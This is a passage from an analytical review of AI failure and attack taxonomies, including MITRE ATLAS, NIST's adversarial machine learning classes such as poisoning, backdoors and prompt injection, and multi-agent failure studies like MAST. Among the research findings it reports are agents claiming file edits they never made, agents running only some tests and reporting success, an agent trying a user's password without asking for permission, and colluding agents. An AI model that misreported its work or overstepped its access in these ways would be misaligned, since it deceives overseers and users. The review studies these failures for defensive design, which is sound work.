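ATLAS had modest predictive success with the OpenClaw cases, because the relevant entries already existed. Usually, though, it follows events. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises it for relying on documented attacks instead of forward-looking scenarios. This is a little too harsh, since "feasible" techniques can enter the catalogue before any criminal uses them. Still, ATLAS can't easily include techniques that researchers haven't yet found.

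Other lists have sometimes covered new threats before ATLAS did. Microsoft's taxonomy described memory poisoning in April 2025, and ATLAS added an entry for it that September. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) reports that the spring 2025 release of ATLAS added 19 techniques for generative AI, such as poisoning the documents that a language model looks up before answering. At most 30 of the 101 techniques in the May 2026 version could have been on the 2021 list, so a designer who relied on that list would have missed most of the current techniques.

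ATLAS also doesn't identify which of its 101 techniques a particular design is vulnerable to. Someone planning a customer service agent has to judge each technique in the matrix, much as an analyst using SHERPA judges each possible error, with the same risk of false alarms.

### Guessing the next technique

MITRE has built a prediction tool for ATT&CK, described in *Technique Inference Engine* (Turner, Carenzo and colleagues, 2025). It is meant to help analysts who have spotted part of an attack guess the rest. The researchers collected 6,236 attack reports, with 43,899 tags showing which techniques each report mentioned. The tags covered 611 of the 637 techniques and sub-techniques in the main ATT&CK matrix.

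The engine works like a system that recommends films. It gives each report and each technique a short list of numbers, four in the best version. It then adjusts these until the following score is high for techniques that appear in a report:

score = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + u₃v₃ + u₄v₄

Here u describes the report and v describes the technique. With invented values of u = (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0.4), a technique with v = (0.8, 0, 0.5, 0.5) scores 0.92 and one with v = (0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0) scores 0.18, so the engine would suggest the first technique before the second.

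Reports often leave out techniques because nobody noticed them or the victim kept them secret. A technique's absence from a report is therefore weak evidence that it wasn't used, and the training gives that absence a thousandth of the weight of a recorded technique. When an analyst enters the techniques seen so far in a new attack, the engine ranks the others by score.

To test it, Turner and colleagues withheld a fifth of the data and measured how many of the withheld techniques appeared near the top of the ranking. They compared this with always suggesting the most common techniques.

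| Suggestions shown | Withheld techniques found by the engine | Found by listing the most common |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 23% |
| 20 | 40% | 34% |
| 50 | 63% | 56% |

The engine does better than a simple list of the most common techniques, but not by much. Attackers tend to repeat themselves, and the top technique appears in about a third of all the reports, so the list does quite well. The 40% figure is therefore less impressive than it looks on its own.

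Many of the suggestions also appear to be false alarms. The reports average about seven techniques each, so withholding a fifth leaves only one or two to find in a typical report. Most of the 20 suggestions must therefore be techniques that nobody recorded, although attackers may have used some of them anyway. This is probably acceptable for an analyst who can check 20 possibilities in a network's logs, but a designer would have to pay for 20 defences.

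In one example, Turner and colleagues entered four techniques from a breach of MITRE's own NERVE network, and the engine predicted six others from the same breach. But the engine starts from an attack already under way. It can't predict a technique missing from ATT&CK, and it doesn't take the target's design as an input.

*Know Your Adversary's Next Move With TIE* (Ross, Cunningham and Sundar, 2024) suggests using the engine to plan realistic test attacks as well as to investigate real ones. A design team could assume that an attacker has succeeded with a technique the team can't fully prevent, look up the techniques that tend to accompany it, and check whether the rest of the system would withstand them.

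MITRE has not announced an equivalent for ATLAS. *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) describes MITRE's 2026 plans, which include a general aim of extending its tools to AI systems. MITRE plans to update the engine to a newer version of ATT&CK and build it into Attack Flow, a tool for drawing sequences of attack steps. Attack Flow will also accept ATLAS techniques, but this would let users draw sequences of those techniques, not predict them. The ATLAS team's public code on GitHub includes MITRE's question-answering agent, which helps people search the catalogue.

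The main obstacle is probably a shortage of data. ATLAS had 42 case studies in November 2025, while the engine learned from about 150 times as many reports. Many attacks on AI systems are demonstrations by researchers, so a model trained on them might learn the habits of researchers instead of criminals. ATT&CK may eventually overlap with ATLAS, since MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that ATT&CK gained AI-focused techniques in October 2026.

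### Starting from what the attacker can do

The US standards agency NIST has a taxonomy that depends less on particular incidents. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker targeting a system that makes predictions, such as one that reads X-rays, may want to make it unavailable, make it give wrong answers (an integrity violation), or extract private information.

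The taxonomy then connects these goals to six capabilities. The sixth row is really a restriction on the first.

| What the attacker can do | Attacks this allows |
|---|---|
| Add or change training data | Data poisoning |
| Change the model itself | Model poisoning |
| Change the inputs to a finished model | Evasion, where an altered input gets a wrong answer |
| Change the source code | Backdoors |
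| Send queries and see the answers | Some evasion attacks, most privacy attacks, and queries that use up computing power |
| Add training data but not choose its labels | "Clean-label" poisoning |

The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box, much as in Microsoft's 2019 list. Vassilev and colleagues explain that white-box attacks are worth studying because they test a system against the worst case, even though few attackers would know so much about it.

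This structure suits a designer because the capabilities are facts about a planned system. Suppose a hospital plans to train a dosing model only on records it has checked, and to let outsiders only send queries. Its designers can give less attention to data poisoning and more to what someone could learn from the model's answers. If they later decide to retrain the model on records from other hospitals, the first row of the table becomes important. The structure comes closer to meeting the test of prediction than anything in ATLAS, although it identifies only which attacks are possible, not how likely they are.

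The same structure might also reveal attacks that nobody has seen. Three goals and six capabilities make 18 combinations, and the taxonomy lists no attack for some of them. For predictive systems, its diagram connects privacy attacks only with sending queries. That gap might lead a designer to ask whether someone who can tamper with training data could make a model leak private information. The question is worth asking, because the part of the taxonomy on generative AI, which covers language models, lists backdoor poisoning as a threat to privacy.

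Vassilev and colleagues did not use gaps in this way, however. They drew on a large literature review, conversations with experts and their own research, and they say they aim to cover "the most widely studied and currently effective attacks". Some gaps may exist because the combination makes no sense, so a team that investigated every gap would face false alarms. There are no figures for how often investigating gaps would be useful.

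A grid also leaves out any row or column that its makers did not think of. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets around restrictions on harmful uses of a model. Combining the original three goals with capabilities would not have produced it. Prompt injection appears under all four goals, so a designer can infer little about the likely harm from the technique alone.

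Like ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy has needed more material on agents. The March 2025 edition covered them in less than a page. In November 2026, NIST published a draft of a new edition that focuses on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them, with comments open until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

The 2025 edition discusses mitigations and their limits in some detail. It warns that common machine learning algorithms have no security proofs like those in cryptography, so many defences are supported only by evidence that they have worked in practice, and new attacks may defeat them.

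### Failures without an attacker

Neither ATLAS nor the NIST taxonomy covers accidents. ATLAS catalogues what adversaries do, and the NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, explicitly excludes design flaws that cause failures such as inaccuracy when no adversary is involved.

Whether ATLAS covers an event can depend only on whether an attacker caused it. ATLAS has an entry for destroying data through an agent's tools. The entry would apply if an attacker had tricked Gray Swan's agent into deleting the other team's file, but no attacker was involved.

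In its comment on that entry, MITRE says that OpenClaw required no approval for destructive operations. Requiring approval could prevent both the accident and the attack, so a list of attacks can give a designer some protection against accidents, but only where the two share a weakness. A team could work through every tactic in ATLAS for the 2016 cleaning robot and secure it thoroughly without considering that it might knock over the vase.

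## Do people classify the same failure alike, and does the label help them fix it?

Norman, Amodei and colleagues, and Microsoft all published lists of failures without testing whether two people would sort the same cases the same way. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) did measure agreement while building the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which names 14 ways groups of language-model agents fail. They then tried to repair some of the failures.

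Six experts started without any categories and read 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from five multi-agent systems. They noted each problem, compared it with earlier ones, and continued until new traces revealed no new kinds of failure. Three annotators then labelled five traces separately, met to settle their disagreements, and rewrote, merged, added or dropped categories. They did this three times and spent about ten hours resolving disagreements.

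| Group | Failure modes | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification, disobeying a role, repeating steps, losing the conversation history, not knowing when to stop | 44% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting from the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent, acting against one's own reasoning | 32% |
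| Checking the result | Stopping too early, checking too little, checking wrongly | 24% |

The shares come from 1,642 traces, most of which only a language model labelled.

In an example of "not knowing when to stop", a mathematics problem about gift bows left out how much ribbon there was. One agent correctly replied that the problem couldn't be solved, but its partner kept telling it to continue. In an example of "not asking for clarification", an agent needed an access token to open a user's Spotify playlists, and tried the account password instead of asking for the token.

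In an example of "ignoring another agent", a painter had seven rooms left, each taking seven hours. One agent answered 49 hours. A second agent reviewed that answer and agreed that the painter needed 49 more hours, but still answered 14. In an example of "checking too little", a shopper bought 20 fish, the agent entered them as costing $20, and nobody noticed the mistake.

The last label describes the missing check but not the misreading that made it necessary, much like "incomplete testing" in Microsoft's 2019 list. Other labels are debatable too. When an agent reported editing a file that it had not changed, Cemri and colleagues classified the failure as "stopping too early", but "checking wrongly" would also have been reasonable. They acknowledge that failures can be hard to classify. For example, if an agent lacks some information, another agent may have withheld it, or the first agent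 may have ignored it or lost it from its history.

### How well people agree

In the final rounds, the annotators' average Cohen's kappa was 0.88. This is high, but it comes from very few traces. Five traces and 14 modes give only 70 yes-or-no decisions. Two annotators who each marked a fifth of these as present would have a kappa of 0.91 if they differed on two decisions, and 0.82 if they differed on four.

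The agreement figure is also a poor guide to how well people who weren't part of the discussions would agree. Ten hours of discussion give annotators a shared understanding, some of which may be missing from the written definitions. Dropping or merging the categories they disagree on also raises agreement, but sometimes makes the list less informative. And because the annotators stopped revising once agreement was high, the final figure may be high partly by chance.

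Cemri and colleagues then applied the finished list to two systems they hadn't used to build it, and annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.79. This is better evidence because the definitions were fixed and the traces were new. But they don't mention bringing in new annotators, and they released only 21 human-labelled traces, which would leave about six for this round.

They also compared the experts' labels with those of a language model, OpenAI's o1. Kappa was 0.77 when the model's instructions included examples the experts had labelled, and 0.58 without them. Even with the examples, the model missed 23% of the failures the experts had marked, and about one in six of its labels was wrong. The lower kappa may be more relevant here, because someone who downloads the list has the definitions but not the experts' experience. A careful human reader might still do better than o1.

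In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) collected 1,196 failures from GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs, and 397 from research papers. They sorted the failures into 65 types and also recorded what was responsible, the stage of the work and the capability involved. In a pilot, agreement between labellers (kappa) was only about 0.3 to 0.4, which they attribute largely to ambiguous borderline cases and inconsistent readings of the finer categories.

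They then wrote clearer rules. For example, choosing the wrong tool in a plan belongs to the planning stage, while sending a malformed request to the right tool belongs to execution. A second annotator, trained on separate cases, labelled 150 of the GitHub failures and 80 of those from papers without seeing the earlier labels. Kappa for the type of failure was 0.65 on the GitHub failures and 0.72 on those from papers. Chance agreement is rare with so many types, so a kappa of 0.65 means the two annotators chose the same type roughly 70% of the time. The clearer rules probably account for much of the improvement, although practice may have helped too.

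Li and colleagues also checked whether MAST could express 50 of their failures. They judged that it could not express 39 when they inspected the cases one by one, and 33 when they matched whole types from their list with MAST's modes. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50 cases (a kappa of about 0.32), so even whether a failure fits MAST depends a good deal on how one checks.

In the other study, *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reduced MAST to four broader categories: breaking a task constraint, repetition or stalled progress, an unresolved error or obstacle, and a mismatch between plan, action and outcome. They ran three multi-agent systems on 200 web tasks each, which produced 536 failures. Three annotators, who had practised on shared examples, labelled every failure independently. Their agreement on the main category was 0.62, measured with a version of kappa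 for more than two annotators.

The kappa of 0.62 needs some caution because it is hard to reconcile with the other figures. All three annotators chose the same main category in 86% of cases. With that much agreement, kappa could be as low as 0.62 only if at least 73% of the labels had gone to a single category. But the largest category has just 38% of the final labels, which a fourth annotator decided after reviewing the others' work.

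Annotators agreed least on repeated or stalled progress. They could mark several categories for each failure, and kappa for whether this one was present was only 0.37. The category combines two MAST modes, "repeating steps" and "not knowing when to stop", which together make up 28% of MAST's labels. It is hard to decide when a retry becomes repetition. Luan and colleagues don't count one justified retry or a retry based on new information, but people can disagree about what was justified.

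An average agreement score can hide categories that people label inconsistently. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), two annotators labelled 200 traces using 12 failure modes. Their pooled kappa was 0.66, but six of the modes fell below 0.5. Trained people with a good set of rules seem to agree moderately well overall but poorly on some categories a designer might care about.

### Which agent, and which step?

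Even a correct label is of limited use if nobody knows where the failure began. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) call this point the decisive error. An agent's mistake at a given step is decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting the later steps to match, would turn the failed run into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

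*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Zhang and colleagues' data. At step 12 of a run, one agent retrieved a table ranking films. The decisive error came at step 16, when another agent compared that ranking with a second one and overlooked *Demon Slayer*, which was in the table. The wrong answer appeared only at step 19, when the system reported that the lists shared five films instead of six.

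This definition can count a harmless early slip as decisive, because correcting the slip would also lead to success if everything afterwards went right. Annotators therefore have to judge which mistakes mattered. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failures, or nearly half an hour on each, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They settled the uncertain cases by discussion, so the labels used to score automated methods are partly negotiated.

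In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested methods for identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step. The best method for agents was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for steps was right 14.2% of the time. Performance was worst on long traces, where people most need help.

Better models alone have not solved this. Deng and colleagues gave GLM-5.2, a 2026 model, the whole trace at once, and the model identified the right agent in 62.5% of cases but the right step in only 17.9%. *ReCast* (2026) reports that three recent models, reading traces one step at a time, found the cause 11% to 32% of the time on this and another set of traces.

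Deng and colleagues' own method does much better. It maps which earlier results each step used, traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects, and then has the model choose the agent and step at fault. With GLM-5.2, it named the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 52.7%. Every method compared in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identified the right agent more often than the right step.

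Models, at least, are much better at locating a failure than at classifying it. On a newer set of traces, in which researchers had planted the errors, Deng and colleagues' method identified the right step 80.3% of the time but the right failure mode only 41.0% of the time. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, but their causes are known in advance, so disagreement among annotators is a less likely explanation for the low score on modes.

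### Using the labels to repair systems

In principle, the right label can save an engineer from fixing the wrong thing. Li and colleagues describe three ways a request to an outside tool can fail. The user might see the same error each time, but the repairs differ. If the agent made up part of the request, the failure calls for a change to the agent. If the request was fine but the service was down, it calls for monitoring the service. If the service sent back a malformed reply and the agent didn't check it, it calls for a check on the service's replies. Li and colleagues did not test any of these repairs.

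Cemri and colleagues tested some fixes. Their best-known case is ChatDev, a simulated software company whose agents play roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester. The agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive before they had dealt with all the requirements, a case of "disobeying a role". Cemri and colleagues changed the instructions so that only the senior agent could end a conversation, and ChatDev's success rate rose from 25.0% to 34.4%.

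The gain amounts to 11 finished programs instead of 8, out of 32 tasks. If the runs were independent, the standard error of this difference would be about 11 percentage points, which is larger than the gain. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the same change raised the score only from 89.6% to 90.3%.

It is also unclear whether the final say made the difference. Cemri and colleagues also rewrote the instructions for several other roles, and told the tester to check edge cases and not settle for superficial ones. Better testing could easily account for three programs. They separately report how often each failure mode occurred in ChatDev's successful and failed runs, and the rate for "disobeying a role" is zero in both. Those may have been different runs, but the failure can't have been very common.

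Cemri and colleagues got somewhat better results from a larger change, in which ChatDev repeated its work until the agent playing the chief technology officer confirmed that the programmers had dealt with every review comment, or until it reached a limit on the number of rounds. With this change, ChatDev completed 13 of the 32 tasks.

The evidence from AG2, a toolkit for building groups of agents, is stronger. Cemri and colleagues gave a pair of agents 200 mathematics problems and repeated each test six times. New instructions with a section on verifying the answer raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75% with GPT-4, and from 84.25% to 89.00% with GPT-4o. Dividing the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier helped about as much with GPT-4o, but had no clear effect with GPT-4.

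Verification is a natural response to "checking too little". But the new instructions also told the agents what to answer when a problem lacked needed information, so once again several things changed at once. A designer who hadn't read a taxonomy might also have thought of asking agents to check their work.

If a label helps people fix a failure, a change aimed at that failure should make that particular failure less common. Cemri and colleagues used o1 to count failures of each mode before and after their changes, and found decreases across different modes in both systems. That is encouraging, but any improvement would probably produce a general decline, whether or not the category described the right problem.

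Some failure modes may also matter less than their frequency suggests. In ChatDev, "repeating steps" occurred in 20% of successful runs and 20% of failed ones. Removing the repetition would probably save money but might not help ChatDev complete many more tasks. "Not knowing when to stop" appeared only in the failed runs, so it may be the better one to fix first.

Cemri and colleagues write that their changes to ChatDev did not improve it substantially, and that reliable systems often need more than isolated fixes. Even the best version failed on 19 of the 32 tasks.

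### Repairing a run or just running it again

Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so a failed task may succeed on a second attempt without a fix. Luan and colleagues built a tool to distinguish successes caused by a fix from those due to chance. It replays the recorded run exactly up to a chosen step, adds an instruction there, and lets the agents continue.

Luan and colleagues' method uses rules and a language model to look for a step with symptoms of one of the four categories. The agent receives an added instruction to reconsider, which includes the category and the evidence from the trace. They compared this method with several alternatives on all 536 failures.

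| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a suspicious step, with its category and evidence | 1 | 20.2% |
| Run the whole task again | Up to 3 | 6.9% |
| Run it again after reflecting on the failed answer | Up to 3 | 4.3% |
| Run it again with general advice from a critic | Up to 3 | 3.7% |
| Return to a random step, with a general instruction | 1 | 3.7% |
| Return to the last step, with a general instruction | 1 | 1.3% |

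One targeted repair therefore succeeded almost three times as often as starting over up to three times. It also had the highest success rate in each of the three systems. This is the strongest evidence here that diagnosing a failure helps fix it.

The result is weaker support for the categories, because the successful method chose a better step and also gave the agent a label and evidence. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these effects. They would have needed another group in which the agent returned to the same suspicious step with only a general instruction. If that had worked nearly as well, the location would have mattered more than the label.

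The comparison with fresh attempts may also be too favourable. Under the study's rules, the plain reruns should have involved at least 1,534 attempts, but its log records only 1,021 calls to the model, fewer than one per attempt. Either the log is incomplete or many attempts ended without calling the model. The rerun instructions also asked only for the final answer and a note on what evidence would be needed, which may have discouraged agents from looking anything up.

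A rerun that counts as a repair may not have fixed the problem. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. Neither the original run nor the rerun found the weather records. The rerun's answer of 30% was a guess from general patterns that happened to match the accepted answer.

Deng and colleagues offer some further evidence that diagnosis helps. They fed their method's diagnoses into Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past traces into written guidance for an agent. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's usual analysis. But these diagnoses also combine a location, a category and an explanation, so the gain can't be credited to the category alone.

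### Guessing the cause from press reports

All of these researchers had full traces. People who classify public incidents usually have only news stories, and the companies involved seldom publish what went wrong. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) developed a way to infer the technical causes of incidents in the AI Incident Database. Annotators record the system's goal, then the methods it probably used, and finally the likely causes of the failure.

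For an incident involving automatic translation, the annotators can tell the system's goal from the news story. They then look up earlier incidents with the same goal and draw on experts' knowledge of how translation systems work and where they tend to fail. They link each label to a passage in the reports and mark it as "known" or "potential".

In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were only "potential", and each incident had nearly four technical causes on average. Marking the uncertainty is sensible, and a list of possible causes could still help an engineer start investigating. Pittaras and McGregor's statistics don't include agreement between annotators. Even high agreement would be hard to interpret, because annotators consult the labels on earlier incidents. A wrong guess about one translation system could influence how they label the next.

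## Does a failure list hold for systems it was not built from?

Annotators could apply MAST fairly consistently to two systems it was not built from, but its labels may still be too general to help anyone fix such systems. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), several of whom had also worked on MAST, describe AdaMAST, a method that generates a separate failure list for each system from that system's own traces.

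### Writing a list for one system

A language model first reads a sample of traces to learn what the system works on, what tends to go wrong in that field and what role each agent plays. A simple program also searches the traces for signs of trouble such as loops, refusals and tool errors. The language model then proposes failure modes, or "codes", along three axes:

- System-level failures call for a change to the software that runs the agents. An agent that repeats itself endlessly is an example.
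- Role-specific failures call for a change to one agent's job. In a system for mathematics competitions, the coordinator received conflicting final answers and did not reconcile them.
- Domain-specific failures call for better knowledge of the subject. An agent answering science questions might calculate consistently but break a law of physics.

Sorting failures by where to fix them should suit designers, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Lists with the three axes did better than the same codes without them by 3.3 percentage points on one set of problems and 1.7 on another, but neither difference was conclusive.

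The model then merges duplicates and drops any code that the traces don't support. Across 203 lists, this reduced the median length from 24 codes to 20, and the finished lists had between 6 and 54.

A list must pass an agreement check before anyone uses it. Four language models separately label five traces that the list's writer has not seen, then discuss their differences and record rules for the hard cases. The list passes if the average kappa between pairs of models reaches 0.75 and its codes cover enough of the failures. Otherwise, the method merges, adds or relabels codes and repeats the check, for up to five rounds.

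The check is easier to pass because the models only have to agree on the broad area of a failure, not on the exact code. Cemri and colleagues also tested the method on TRAIL, a set of 117 traces that four software engineers had already labelled. A panel of models using an AdaMAST list matched the engineers with a kappa of 0.725 on three broad areas (reasoning, planning and system), but only about 0.34 on 20 specific categories. The researchers accept that the check shows that a list is consistent, not that it is correct.

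The TRAIL test did produce one encouraging result. With the same models and instructions, the AdaMAST list, which a model wrote from the traces, gave closer agreement with the engineers' judgement on the broad areas (a kappa of 0.682) than TRAIL's own hand-written list (0.516), even though the engineers had used TRAIL's list themselves.

### How much the lists overlap

If the same failures occurred everywhere, AdaMAST would keep writing the same list. To check, Cemri and colleagues compared lists for six domains, including competitive programming, science questions and a simulated marketplace. They measured Jaccard overlap, which is the number of codes two lists share divided by the number of different codes in the two lists together. Two lists of 16 codes with four in common contain 28 different codes, so their overlap is

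4 / (16 + 16 − 4) ≈ 0.14

The average overlap between the six lists was also 0.14. When the researchers grouped the codes into broad families, such as looping, running out of context and breaking the required format, the average rose to 0.50. Two lists of six families each would have that overlap if they shared four.

The lower figure follows partly from how AdaMAST works, so it is weaker evidence against fixed lists than it appears. Domain-specific codes can hardly recur in another domain, so two systems with exactly the same general failures could still have a low overlap. For example, the lists for science questions and the marketplace shared the same six system-level codes, and had ten and eight other codes respectively. If none of the others matched, the overlap would be 6 / (16 + 14 − 6) = 0.25.

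Differences in naming might lower the figure further, since a model could describe the same failure differently on two occasions. The paper doesn't give the overlap between two lists written separately for the same system, which would be a useful baseline. The lists may also agree on general failures partly because the same model wrote them, each time proposing common failures first and then keeping those that the traces support.

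A short general list probably transfers between systems, though it loses detail. Someone designing the marketplace could learn from MAST that agents may check their work too little, but not that they bargain badly, a failure on the marketplace's own list.

### Systems unlike the ones behind MAST

Some settings are a harder test of a general list than a change of subject is. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied agents that investigate IT outages by searching logs and alerts. They used MAST to describe how the agents abandoned plans and repeated tool calls, but they needed their own categories for problems with the search itself. Often an agent never reached the faulty component, even though a chain of dependencies linked it to the component that raised the alert. In other cases the evidence existed but the agent never retrieved it. One could file both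 problems under MAST's "checking too little", but an engineer couldn't tell from that label where the search had gone wrong.

MAST also assumes that all the agents are on the same side. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* They recorded more than 2,500 runs in which each agent kept private files and worked for a different person or organisation, such as a buyer or a seller. They derived 20 failure modes from these runs, in four categories: finding other agents and delegating to them, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and acting faithfully for one's own side.

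When agents represent different parties, some of MAST's labels no longer describe failures. MAST counts "withholding information" as a failure, but a law firm's agent has to withhold privileged documents from other firms, and a buyer's agent should not reveal the most the buyer would pay. In these cases, leaking the information is the failure. Other new failures include sellers' agents colluding and two parties filing conflicting records of the same deal.

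Other failure modes are familiar. In one run, an agent working on an antitrust case reported that it had not reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it, but it had never asked for the report, which another agent had. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. "Checking too little" therefore also occurs in this setting, and it may matter more here because the other agent might have a reason to lie.

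They also found that whether the leading agent contacted the others depended mostly on whether its instructions named the documents those agents held. A directory of the other agents was not enough. This was true of every model they tried, so a designer could read the instructions before the first run and expect the leading agent not to contact the others if the instructions don't mention what they have.

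### Does a system do better with its own list?

Cemri and colleagues compared MAST with lists written for particular systems. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5 used SWE-agent, a program that lets a model edit and run code, to try to repair 50 faults in real software. In three of the four versions, which differed only in the content of the review, the agent had to stop and review its work after exploring the code, after its first edits and before submitting.

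| What the agent used to review its work | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no reviews) | 25 of 50 | 50% |
| Free-text reflection | 30 of 50 | 60% |
| MAST | 34 of 50 | 68% |
| The system's own list | 35 of 50 | 70% |

The system's own list beat MAST by two percentage points, or one task. Even the gap between free-text reflection and MAST was only four tasks, and each version had only one run. The ordering is plausible, but another run could easily change it.

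The failures changed more clearly than the scores. The most common failure without reviews was a repair that included changes that didn't belong in it, which fell from 13 cases to none with the system's own list. Relying on improvised tests did not become less common, with 12 cases without reviews and 14 with the list. Perhaps an agent can spot stray changes in its repair once told to look, but can't as easily judge whether its tests were thorough enough.

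Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gave a similar result on the same 50 tasks when running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Over three repetitions, it succeeded in 96 of 150 attempts without a list, 101 with MAST and 106 with its own list. Compared with no list, its own list added ten percentage points in one repetition, eight in another and two in the third. Cemri and colleagues say the benefit is turning occasional successes into reliable ones, but the number of tasks solved in all three repetitions rose only from 27 to 28.

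An experiment on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, tested a different use. For each task, a judge saw five recorded attempts without their results and had to choose one that had succeeded. The table gives the share of tasks on which the judge chose a successful attempt, for attempts by two agents.

| What the judge used | Terminus-2 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| No judge (one attempt) | 61.8% | 57.5% |
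| A general method with no failure list | 71.2% | 61.2% |
| MAST | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| Terminal-Bench's own list | 73.0% | 72.4% |
| A list for Olympiad mathematics | 74.2% | 72.4% |

With a third agent, ForgeCode, MAST and the matching list both came close to the highest score possible.

The benchmark's own list did better than MAST by three or four tasks. But a list for Olympiad mathematics did just as well, so the fit between list and system can't explain the difference. Cutting the matching list from 44 codes to five also made no difference with Terminus-2. The judge also used simple signals from the traces and learned which ones were reliable, and the researchers think this accounts for much of its performance.

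The best evidence for using a system's own failure list comes from a search program that repeatedly rewrote a group of agents in response to reports of their failures. Cemri and colleagues tested the resulting systems on 655 new Olympiad problems. The system that came from free-text reports solved 87.9%, the one from MAST 89.5%, and the one from its own list 91.9%. The gap between the last two is about 16 problems, but each system came from a single search, and two searches might find designs of different quality by luck.

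The wording of the diagnoses may not matter much. On a set of mathematics problems, the search program averaged 56.7% when it received the diagnoses as codes and 61.1% when it received the same diagnoses as ordinary prose, a difference within the noise. Most of the benefit in these experiments seems to come from diagnosing failures at all, with a smaller and less certain gain from using a list that fits the system. MAST and AdaMAST share authors, so there is little reason to suspect that they put MAST at a disadvantage, but a comparison by people with no stake in either would be more convincing.

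### Telling a failed run from a successful one

A good list might also help someone recognise a failed run without knowing the right answer. Cemri and colleagues showed two Qwen models new runs from a system and asked whether each run had succeeded. In some tests, the models also saw earlier runs with their results, or a list that AdaMAST had written from those runs. The scores below are for tests that used 20 earlier runs. Each score is the average of the accuracy on successful runs and on failed runs, so guessing would score 0.5.

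| What the model also saw | Mathematics, smaller model | Mathematics, larger model | Terminal-Bench, smaller model | Terminal-Bench, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.850 | 0.840 | 0.800 |
| 20 earlier runs | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.820 | 0.830 |
| A list from those runs | 0.925 | 0.858 | 0.800 | 0.780 |

The list did about as well as the full runs while using far less text, as the researchers emphasise, but providing neither also worked about as well. The list helped slightly on mathematics and hurt slightly on Terminal-Bench.

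When the models had to apply the list more strictly, going through it code by code and quoting evidence before deciding, their scores on mathematics fell by 0.13 to 0.24. They identified real faults in successful runs and then labeled those runs as failures. A designer who works through a long checklist could make the same mistake.

Successful runs often contain faults. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined debates in which several models discuss a question over several rounds. Of 500 debates that ended in the right answer, 91.2% contained at least one error. Mistakes in reasoning occurred in 35% of both successful and failed debates. Failures to recover from a mistake occurred in 94% of failed debates and 37% of successful ones. Part of that difference is to be expected, because a group that ends with the wrong answer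 has, almost by definition, not recovered.

The evidence is mixed on whether poor verification distinguishes failed runs from successful ones. In the first repetition of the Claude Code experiment, the most common failure was running only some of the tests and reporting success. It appeared in 61 of 150 runs, and 41% of those runs failed, compared with 34% of all runs. Changing far more of the code than the repair needed appeared in only 12 runs, but 11 of them failed. An engineer who started with the most common failure on the list would have been working on the less serious of the two.

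### Warnings during a run, and forecasts before one

All those judgements came after the run had finished. Pitre and colleagues also trained early-warning models to predict whether a particular error will begin in the next round of a debate. The models use how much the agents disagree, how often they change their answers and their stated confidence, but not the text they write.

The results depend heavily on the error. Premature consensus, where agents agree before they have checked the evidence, would occur in about 44 of 100 debates like the ones in the study. The model would give a warning in about 50 debates, and 30 of those warnings would be right, so it would miss 14 cases and raise 20 false alarms. It would be right about 66 debates, compared with 56 for someone who never gave a warning.

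The model did much better at predicting that a group would fail to recover after an agent answered "unknown". This failure would occur in about 31 of 100 debates, and the model would catch 23 of them with three false alarms. For failure to recover from a disagreement, the model was hardly more accurate than never warning (58% against 55%). The researchers chose equal numbers of debates that ended in right and wrong answers, so the ratio of correct warnings to false alarms would differ in ordinary use.

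Such warnings could help whoever runs the debate, but they come too late for someone choosing a design. Pitre and colleagues provide more relevant evidence for designers by changing one feature of the system at a time. Letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Increasing the group from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures, but reasoning errors became rarer and groups more often overruled a minority that was right. Putting some agents in charge of others made the group go back and forth between answers less often, but didn't reduce failures overall.

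A designer could use these results to predict some changes in the pattern of failures. However, team size, roles, hierarchy and choice of model made no statistically detectable difference to how often the most important failures occurred, which were groups agreeing too early or ignoring a correction.

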